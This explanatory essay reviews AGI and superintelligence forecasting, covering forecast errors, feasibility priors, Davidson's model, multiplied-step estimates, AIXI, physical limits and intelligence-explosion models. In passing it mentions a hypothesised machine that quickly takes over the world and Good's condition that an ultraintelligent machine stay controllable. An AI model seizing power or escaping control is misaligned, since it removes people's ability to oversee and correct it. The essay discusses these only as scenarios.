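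In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which made him more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. LEAP's later forecasts were not much more accurate. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours.

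Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts had put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter had put it at 30% or less. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who expected rapid progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

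Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. The researchers' 28-year error about mathematics therefore does not imply an equally large error about AGI. A machine has to do nearly everything to count as AGI, and the last abilities it needs may not arrive any earlier than forecasters expected.

The best-known predictions have mostly erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and four were wrong. For example, Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But a prediction that something will happen by a certain date can fail only by being too early, while Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions can fail only by being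 too late. Neither list is therefore a fair test of whether people generally expect too much or too little.

Some forecasts are too vague to score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), discusses an example from the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report's list of nine predictions ends with "AGI 2027", which it does not define. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But if the leading model of late 2027 is as uneven in ability as those of 2026, he could defend either verdict on AGI.

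The surveys and Todd's comparison suggest that people who follow AI closely have tended to update their forecasts too little. Stephanie Chan, one of 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote that progress kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised in the same direction should revise the forecast by more than the latest evidence seems to require. It is hard to say how much more, because a trend can slow down.

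### What forecasters disagree about

Doubt that AGI is possible explains very little of the spread in these dates, because the pollsters mostly excluded it. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages, and LEAP asked for a year on the assumption that AGI would arrive. The AI Futures Project's late dates don't reflect such doubt either. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by October 2070, so he must have thought it at least 90% likely to be possible.

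Definitions account for more of the variation in forecasts. Within a single survey, the forecasts for "all tasks" and "all jobs" were 69 years apart, a larger gap than the one between most of the groups described here.

Even people who use the same definition differ greatly about how fast AI will progress. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland work together, share a model and were forecasting the same milestone, but in August the dates by which they gave it a 90% chance of arriving were up to forty years apart. Inside knowledge doesn't obviously settle such differences. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff may know more about what is coming, but people who doubt that AI will improve quickly are also less likely to take a job at an AI company.

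Many researchers also doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, and people often mistake this for doubt about AGI itself. In 2025, an AAAI panel on the future of AI research reported that 76% of the researchers it surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could agree and still expect AGI in 2035 by another route, if they thought someone would find the missing idea by 2030.

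About a third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought that a completely unknown method might be among the main contributors to human-level machines, yet the group's median date for such machines was still 2040. The respondents also judged known methods poorly. More of them chose cognitive science than artificial neural networks, which ranked fourth and are now the basis of every leading system.

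## How doubt about feasibility changes a forecast

Many forecasts of AGI, including the LEAP panel's median year of 2050, give a date on the assumption that it will arrive. To get the overall chance of AGI by a given date, we also need to allow for the possibility that nobody can build it. Let p be the probability that people can build AGI at all, and let F(t) be the probability that it arrives within t years if they can. Then

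chance of AGI within t years = p × F(t).

Someone who is 80% sure that AGI is feasible, and who thinks that a feasible AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, should put the overall chance of AGI within twenty years at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

### Early dates and late dates

Suppose that if AGI is feasible, it has the same chance of arriving every year, about 3.4%, which gives a conditional median of 20 years:

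F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20).

The overall chance then reaches q after 20 × log₂(p/(p − q)) years, provided q is less than p. The table gives the number of years for several values of p and q.

| Probability that AGI is feasible | 10% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 20 | 40 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 22 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 28 | 80 | never |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | never | never | never |

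When p, the probability that AGI is possible, falls from 1 to 0.8, the 10% date becomes less than a year later and the median eight years later. The time until the 75% date doubles, and the forecast never reaches 90%, because the overall chance can never exceed p.

Multiplying by 0.8 removes a fifth of the probability at every date, but the curve takes much longer to recover that loss at later dates. After three years the loss is two percentage points, and the curve is still rising by more than two points a year. After 66 years the loss is 18 points, and the curve is only eight points below its ceiling of 80%. Other curves would give different numbers, but most also flatten later, so the late dates would still move most.

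Doubt about feasibility is therefore a poor reason to dismiss early dates, which matter most for deciding when to start work on control. In this example, p would have to fall from 1 to 0.2 to move the 10% date from three years to twenty. Doubts about speed have a much larger effect. Doubling the conditional median to 40 years moves the 10% date to about six years, while p would have to fall to about 0.53 to do the same.

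### When the pace is uncertain too

A single curve is often a bad description of what somebody believes. A person might find the arguments for very slow progress and for very fast progress about equally convincing, and also suspect that AGI is impossible. Suppose this person gives a probability of 20% to never, 40% to a slow future with a median of 200 years (roughly the low end of Hanson's estimate), and 40% to a fast future with a median of 10 years. With a constant yearly chance in both futures, the chance of AGI within ten years is

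0.4 × (1 − 2^(−10/200)) + 0.4 × (1 − 2^(−10/10)) ≈ 0.014 + 0.200,

or about 21%. The fast future contributes nearly all of it.

The overall median of about 84 years can be misleadingly reassuring. If we knew only the median and assumed a constant yearly chance, we would put the chance within ten years at 8%, well under half the correct figure. The median also doesn't show that this person considers 84 years an unlikely wait in the fast future and a fairly short one in the slow future.

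Persuading this person that AGI is definitely possible might change their ten-year forecast very little. If they moved all of the 20% for "never" to the slow future, the chance within ten years would rise only from 21% to 22%. If they moved it all to the fast future, the chance would rise to 31%. Near-term planning depends on how much probability the fast future gets, and someone can give it 40% while seriously doubting that AGI is possible.

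### What it means that AGI has not arrived

Every year without AGI is some evidence that people can't build it. Imagine 100 worlds, with AGI feasible in 80 of them. If half of the feasible worlds get AGI within twenty years, 60 worlds are still without it, and it is feasible in 40 of those. An observer in one of the 60 should lower the probability that AGI is feasible from 0.8 to 40/60, or about 0.67. In general, the new probability is

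p(1 − F) / (1 − pF),

where F is the chance that AGI would have arrived by now if it were feasible.

People find this sort of reasoning difficult. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked 61 students about a lost letter that had an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, or about an equivalent wait for a bus. If the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk is 67%, by the same arithmetic as before. None of the students got a full set of numbers right. Many kept the chance at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others subtracted ten points per drawer, which gives 40% after four and is much too low.

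The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises instead, from 10% at the start to 17% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven, because fewer drawers remain. A searcher can reasonably become less confident that the letter is in the desk but more hopeful about the next drawer. This depends on never searching the same drawer twice. Falk and colleagues contrast it with a drunk man trying keys from a bunch that may not contain the right one. He can't remember which keys he has tried, so each failure lowers both his long-run hope and his hope for the next attempt.

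Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI is possible and that, if it is, researchers have the same chance of building it each year, with a median wait of 20 years. The chance of AGI in the coming year then falls from 2.7% to 2.3% after twenty years of failure, because the failures make it less likely that AGI is possible. If researchers were instead working through a limited list of approaches, the chance could rise as they ruled each one out.

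Years without AGI are strong evidence only against forecasts under which it should probably have arrived by now. If the median time to AGI, assuming it is possible, were 200 years, twenty years without it would lower p, the probability that it is possible, only from 0.8 to 0.79. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar point by imagining a coin tossed once a year to decide whether AI arrives. If the coin gave AI 10% of the time, the chance of 56 years without AI would be only 0.3%. Such a run would be unremarkable if the coin gave AI once in 200 tosses, or once in two million, so it provides almost no evidence about which of those two coins is being tossed.

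The same thing happens to the mixture of slow and fast futures. After twenty years without AGI, the probability of "never" rises from 20% to 30%, and the probability of the fast future falls from 40% to 15%. The chance of AGI in the next ten years drops from 21% to 9%, mostly from losing confidence in fast progress rather than from growing more confident that AGI is impossible.

Companies might keep spending on AGI even if it were impossible, so their continued spending may not be a sign that it can be built. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who decides in each period which of several projects to fund, when at most one, and possibly none, can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the researcher's best plan is to continue until a project succeeds, so the search never ends if none can.

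### Why visible progress changes the calculation

The updating formula includes only the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet. That would be enough in a search for a letter, where an empty drawer shows only that the letter isn't in it, but AI research produces a great deal of other information that the formula leaves out.

The probability that AGI is feasible can rise even while AGI fails to arrive, if machines make enough progress in the meantime. Suppose the probability starts at 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. If half of the feasible worlds would have had AGI by now, its absence halves the odds to 2 to 1. Suppose also that machines have learned to do things that are three times as likely in a world where AGI is feasible but late as in a world where it is impossible. The odds then rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86.

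The factor of three is invented, and the right number depends on why someone doubts that AGI is feasible. Someone who thought no program could find a deep mathematical proof should have changed their mind a great deal by late 2026, while someone who thinks the obstacle is learning a job over several months has seen much less evidence against that view. A long stall in AI progress would lower the odds that AGI is feasible, especially if computing power and research staff kept growing.

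Progress also affects F(t), and for anyone who already thought AGI was likely to be possible, this effect is probably larger than the effect on p. Raising p from 0.8 to its maximum of 1 would multiply the chance of AGI within ten years by only 1.25. Evidence that shortened the conditional median from 200 years to 10 would multiply that chance by about fifteen.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

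*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report written for Open Philanthropy, examines how much the long failure to build AGI should count if we set aside everything known about how AI works. It considers what someone isolated since 1956, when the field began, should have believed at the start of 2021. Once a year, this imagined person hears how many researchers and how much computing power the field is using, and whether AGI exists yet. The report defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

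Davidson begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + 2). There were 64 failures from 1957 to 2020, so the rule puts the chance of AGI at 1/66 in 2021 and 20% by the end of 2036.

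But Laplace's rule also gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious goal. Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with a larger number, m:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + m).

Before any trial has failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/m. Davidson calls this the first-trial probability, and it represents how easy AGI seemed before anyone tried to build it. After N failed trials, the chance of success within the next k trials is k/(N + m − 1 + k). If m is 100, N is 64 and k is 16, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/179, or about 9%.

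The choice of m depends on comparisons with other technologies. Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives most weight to ambitious but feasible goals of serious scientific fields. For example, physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atomic bomb by 1945. Based on such cases, Davidson allows at least a 5% chance of success in the first fifty years, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 or more. Only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions seem comparable to AGI in their effects on work and society, and their rarity suggests a maximum of about 1/100. Davidson settles on 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

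These comparisons are highly subjective, as Davidson says repeatedly. The main one also assumes that the goal is feasible, so it can help estimate F(t) but not p. Davidson separately gives impossibility an initial probability, which rises with each year of failure. The table shows the results when that probability starts at 20%. The second column, calculated from the formula for k trials, gives the chance that AGI would have arrived by 2020 if it were feasible.

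| First-trial probability | AGI by 2020, if feasible | Probability in 2020 that AGI is impossible | AGI by 2036, ignoring impossibility | AGI by 2036, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 6% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/10 | 88% | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy had to conclude by 2020 that it was probably impossible, while someone who had always expected it to be hard learned very little from those 64 years of failure. Davidson concludes that failure alone cannot justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. A lower estimate requires either other evidence or having expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

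Counting each calendar year as one trial doesn't account for how quickly the field was growing. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4% a year, so Davidson also tries counting each 4% increase as one trial. The number of AI researchers seemed to be growing by 11% a year, which gives nearly three trials a year and raises the central estimate for 2036 to 8%. Counting increases in computing power instead raises it to 15%.

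One of the computing models closely resembles the desk example. It assumes that AGI needs more computation than running a human brain for a short time, and very probably no more than rerunning evolution would take. That range covers twenty powers of ten, which act as the drawers. Each starts with a 4% chance of containing the amount AGI needs, which leaves a 20% chance that AGI needs even more. Each time computation reaches another power of ten without producing AGI, the chance that the next one will be enough rises. The model gives a 15% to 29% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on how much companies spend.

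Davidson's overall estimate gives equal weight to forecasts based on years, researchers and computing power, and starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. The central estimates of the probability of AGI are 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%). The blog Cold Takes adds a central estimate of 13% by 2060.

By design, all of this leaves out how close present systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. Davidson warned that the omission probably made the near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. It has probably made them too low since then, because AI systems have learned to complete day-long programming jobs and prove conjectures that had been open for decades. Updating the simplest version to the end of 2026, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, adds only six more years without AGI as evidence. The chance of AGI in the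 following year falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and the chance by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, mostly because fewer years remain.

This means nobody should quote 8% by 2036 as a current forecast. It does not show that the method is wrong, because Davidson meant the method to give people a starting point to adjust once they looked at the evidence about AI itself.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can instead list everything that has to happen before AGI exists and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this with ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*.

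| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Engineers invent cheap, capable robots and produce them in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% |
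| Caution after harm from AI does not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The target is much harder to meet than most definitions of AGI because it requires machines to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. A highly capable program that cost $1,000 an hour would not qualify, nor would one that could do every office job but not repair a pipe.

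The steps are not independent. If researchers found much better algorithms, for instance, running costs would probably fall too. The probabilities can still be multiplied, as long as each one is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that some of their factors were "massively correlated", but said they had allowed for this. They gave 46% for chips and electricity because people would have strong reasons to build factories and power stations if AGI were already cheap and capable. Without that condition, their figure would have been much lower.

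The method is valid but very hard to carry out, because few people would instinctively adjust their estimates by enough. Suppose a project has five steps whose success depends largely on whether AI can do AI research, and there is a 50% chance that it can. If it can, each step has a 90% chance of success, and if it can't, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these five chances gives about 3%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%. To reach it step by step, the forecaster has to raise the estimate for the second step from 50% to 82% after assuming that the first has succeeded, and the estimate for the third to 89% after assuming that the first two have.

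*Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%. The original 2% may have been reasonable, but the later stages should have looked much easier once Trump had passed the earlier ones.

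Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the multiple-stage fallacy, argues that a forecaster can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, and the effect compounds when the stages are multiplied. Ten steps at 90% each give an overall probability of 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute their low estimate to uncertainty about each step. But a 0.4% chance amounts to 99.6% confidence that the event won't happen, which is a surprisingly confident conclusion to draw from uncertainty.

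Christiano raised a different objection in the discussion of their forecast, arguing that many of the steps can make up for one another. An inefficient program could still be cheap enough to run if chips became cheap enough, and excellent software could get useful work out of mediocre robots. Requiring every factor to reach its own target is like requiring all five students in a group to score above average before agreeing that the group's average is high. If each student independently has an even chance of scoring above average, all five will do so only 3% of the time, but the group's average will be high about half the time. Christiano also thought it misleading to treat wars and other setbacks as separate hurdles, because a war that delays AGI by three years matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in the three years before the deadline.

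Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had counted only setbacks severe enough to push AGI past 2043, and had considered a wide range of computing needs. They thought the main disagreement was over how quickly AI would improve itself. If AI improves itself quickly, that one development makes most of the technical steps easier, and the probabilities they assigned are too low. METR's 2026 estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research supports Christiano on this point, although it is little evidence about robots or power stations.

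A list of necessary steps can also leave out alternative routes. If five independent approaches each had a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2043, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41%. Real approaches overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a forecaster who listed only the steps for one approach would miss most of that probability.

We can infer almost nothing about p from the 0.4% forecast, even if we take it at face value. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected substantially better odds after 2043, and most of their steps concern cost, factories and politics. Someone certain that AGI is possible could accept every number on their list.

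## Whether superintelligence is possible and how soon after AGI

Superintelligence can follow AGI only if intelligence can go far beyond the human level and people or machines can work out how to reach that level. A superintelligence would have to exceed people at nearly everything, and it isn't obvious how to compare two minds across so many abilities.

### A scale for comparing minds

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a way to do it. They went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

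Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a job, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
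- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

One of the environments is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, an agent that notices the bias may earn more.

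The score is higher for systems that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very badly because it would be useless in almost every environment except chess. A crude learner that mostly repeats whatever earned rewards before would score higher.

Each extra binary digit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose program is ten digits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58.

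*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights do cause a practical problem, because the simplest environments dominate the total and complex tasks such as running a hospital count for little. A machine could outscore every human by playing trivial games slightly better. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in handling the senses. A high score would therefore not guarantee superintelligence in the usual sense, but the formula does show that general intelligence can be defined precisely without reference to humans.

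### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. It chooses each action in three steps:

1. It treats every computable environment as a possible description of its own situation, and starts by giving simpler ones more probability.
2. It updates these probabilities to fit what it has observed so far.
3. It considers every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

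AIXI does best on average but can still do badly in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who gives a player $10 for each "yes" but shoots the player at the thirteenth. An intelligent player would keep saying "yes", and so would AIXI if it had no evidence that it would be shot.

No computer can run AIXI, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those never stop, and no general method can identify all of them.

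A program can approach some uncomputable quantities by giving better answers the longer it runs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can approach exact AIXI in this way. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and a program that has found no difference so far can't rule out a tiny one. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best doesn't need to settle such ties, and Leike and Hutter showed that a program can approach a suitably defined version of it.

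Working approximations are much more limited. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, as the most powerful up to that time. The measure itself is also hard to use as a test because a computer can only approach the true score, as Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

AIXI is sometimes presented as evidence that superintelligence is possible, but it is weak evidence, because no physical machine could be AIXI. Real machines might still stall just above the human level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for each equal step in intelligence. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

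### What physics allows

Physical comparisons between brains and computers give a better reason to expect room above the human level.

| | Human brain | Digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | A neuron takes up to about a thousandth of a second to fire | A processor completes several billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | About 100 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
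| Size and power | Fits in a skull and uses about 20 watts | A large data centre fills several buildings and uses 100 million watts or more |
| Copying | Nobody can copy a brain | Exact copies, including everything the program has learned |

A nerve signal takes about a thousandth of a second to cross ten centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels 200 kilometres in that time, so the parts of a machine the size of a small country could exchange signals as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

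These ratios do not mean that a computer would think millions of times faster than a person. The brain's neurons all work at once, and by Shulman and Bostrom's figures a computer may need more than a million operations to simulate one neuron for a second. Speed is also different from intelligence, as Chalmers points out. A mediocre physicist who thought ten times as fast would still be mediocre, but would do ten years' work in a year.

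Copying may matter more than speed. A hospital that needs a thousand more surgeons has to wait for a thousand people to train, but a company that has trained one capable program can run as many copies as its computers allow. Genewein and colleagues add that the copies could share what each one learns far faster than people can teach one another.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same work to a third, for a combined factor of 11.25. If tenfold growth continued for a decade, a company that can run one copy of a program today could run ten billion. But investment would have to grow nearly 10,000-fold, far beyond the size of the world economy. Without any growth in investment,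 they expect costs to fall at least fourfold a year, so after ten years a company could still run about a million copies for today's price of one.

A million human-level machines might or might not amount to a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues reserve that term for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A million copies could probably meet this standard on work that divides into separate pieces, such as searching software for faults. They would help much less on work that depends on one exceptional insight. For example, a thousand ordinary chess players who voted on each move would probably still lose to Magnus Carlsen.

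Physics limits what any computer can do. No signal can travel faster than light, and a given amount of matter can compute only so fast, just as a given region can hold only so much information. Landauer's principle also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. But even if the brain were already as efficient as this limit allows, a data centre using 100 million watts would have five million times as much power.

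Other limits are more likely to matter in practice. A superintelligence would have to wait for slow experiments to finish and could not measure everything. It also could not play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games. But people face the same limits, and chess programs beat people without playing perfectly.

Humans may be close to a ceiling on general intelligence, or people may be able to build minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers mentions both ideas and finds neither very plausible. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had reached the highest level that physics permits, especially since the birth canal limits the size of a newborn's brain.

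### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument that superintelligence would come quickly. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

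Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Chalmers's quotation of the passage ends there, but the fuller version in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument begins with a machine that is already far better than any human, so it doesn't cover the step from AGI to that machine. Chalmers fills in the missing part by distinguishing three levels:

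- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first level, then decades for each of the next two steps, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for those steps. This is a much milder claim than people often associate with an intelligence explosion. In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson contrasts it with a scenario he had debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a harmless-looking machine in a basement becomes powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

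The step from AI to AI+ depends on the AI having been built by a method that is easy to improve. Most software methods are like this, since engineers can refine a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Brain emulation may not be, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Chalmers expects emulations to help researchers find a method they can extend.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could easily be false. If the first generation were 10% more intelligent than its designers, and each later generation gained half as much as the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), intelligence would keep rising but never exceed that of the original designers by more than about 21%.

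Chalmers shows that the argument needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it, so intelligence need not be a single quantity. This version fits current AI well, because companies already use programs that write code to develop their successors. It also allows for an uneven result, in which machines become extraordinary engineers but remain poor at work that has little to do with engineering.

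### A model of machines doing the research

A simple model shows how much depends on diminishing returns. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to improve AI, and each doubling of their capability doubles the speed of research. Suppose also that each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. A low value of r means that further progress quickly gets harder. The time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one, is then

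2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 2, each interval is about 0.71 times as long as the last. When the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and even an infinite number of doublings would take only

12 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months.

If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows down even though machines do all the research. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time.

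| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14, 17, 20 | 25 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 12, 10, 8.7, 7.4 | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 5 | 12, 6.9, 4, 2.3 | 2.3 years |

Some well-known forecasts are even more extreme. Yudkowsky once assumed that every doubling of computing speed takes two years of work by the machines. Because the machines work twice as fast after each doubling, the intervals are two years, one year, six months and so on, which add up to four years. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) takes a model from Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

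Nothing physical becomes infinite, so all these models must fail at some point. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century. A famous model from 1960 fitted the past data and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed as people started having fewer children.

It is also unclear what a thousandfold increase in capability would mean, because capability in the model is whatever makes research go faster. A system that did research a thousand times as fast as people might be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, or it might only make the discoveries people would have made, sooner.

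### Estimating r

Past progress gives a rough way to estimate r. If research effort multiplies by a each year while capability grows steadily by a factor of b, then

r = log b ÷ log a.

Thorstad uses the history of computer chips as evidence that ideas get harder to find. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. This shows diminishing returns, but the period contained about 21 doublings, so each one needed only about 14% more research effort than the last. That makes r, the number of capacity doublings per doubling of research effort, about 5. If researchers had become twice as productive with every doubling of capacity, chip progress would have sped up dramatically.

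A faster chip does not make its designers think faster. The estimate also leaves out the rising cost of chip factories. Thorstad notes that many forecasters expected this kind of chip progress to end in the 2020s, so r can fall as a technology matures.

For AI software, the answer depends on what counts as research effort. Genewein and colleagues report that each year, algorithms have needed about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same performance. If effort means the number of AI researchers, which grew 11% a year according to Davidson's 2021 report, r is about 10. If it means computing power for experiments, and this has grown as fast as computing power for the largest training runs, about fourfold a year, r is about 0.8. Some estimates put the improvement in algorithms at sixfold a year instead, which would raise this second value of r to about 1.3.

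The lower figures are probably more relevant if AI does the research, because researchers would then be plentiful and computing power scarce. These figures fall on both sides of 1, so the evidence does not settle whether progress would speed up or slow down if computing power stayed fixed. Even at 0.8, though, the model gives a thousandfold improvement within about 25 years, and extra computing power would shorten that time.

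### What could slow an explosion

In September 2026, a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton published a white paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), the group thought a year's worth of advances could occur within weeks. They estimated that once AI reaches expert level at research, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But they considered an explosion far from certain, and said that limited computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it.

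In the model with r = 2, the ninth doubling takes only about three weeks and comes a little over three years after the start. Now suppose that three of the first twelve months are a training run that nobody can shorten. Every doubling then takes at least three months, however fast the rest of the work becomes, so a year's progress never happens in weeks. But ten doublings still take only about five years, compared with 3.3 years without the delay. Delays of this kind are therefore a much stronger argument against the most extreme scenarios than against fast progress.

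Limited computing power could be a more serious obstacle. If each experiment needs more of it than the last, a million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for access to machines. Better algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same machines, but making more chips requires new factories, which take years to build.

If progress comes from many small improvements, as Hanson thinks, one machine is less likely to leap suddenly ahead of everyone else. Progress could still accelerate, and in the model it does whenever r is above 1.

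AI was already speeding up AI research by late 2026, but people still chose the research directions. The model assumes that machines do everything. If people must still do even a tenth of the work, and can't do it any faster, research as a whole can become at most ten times as fast.

### Google DeepMind's pathways and bottlenecks

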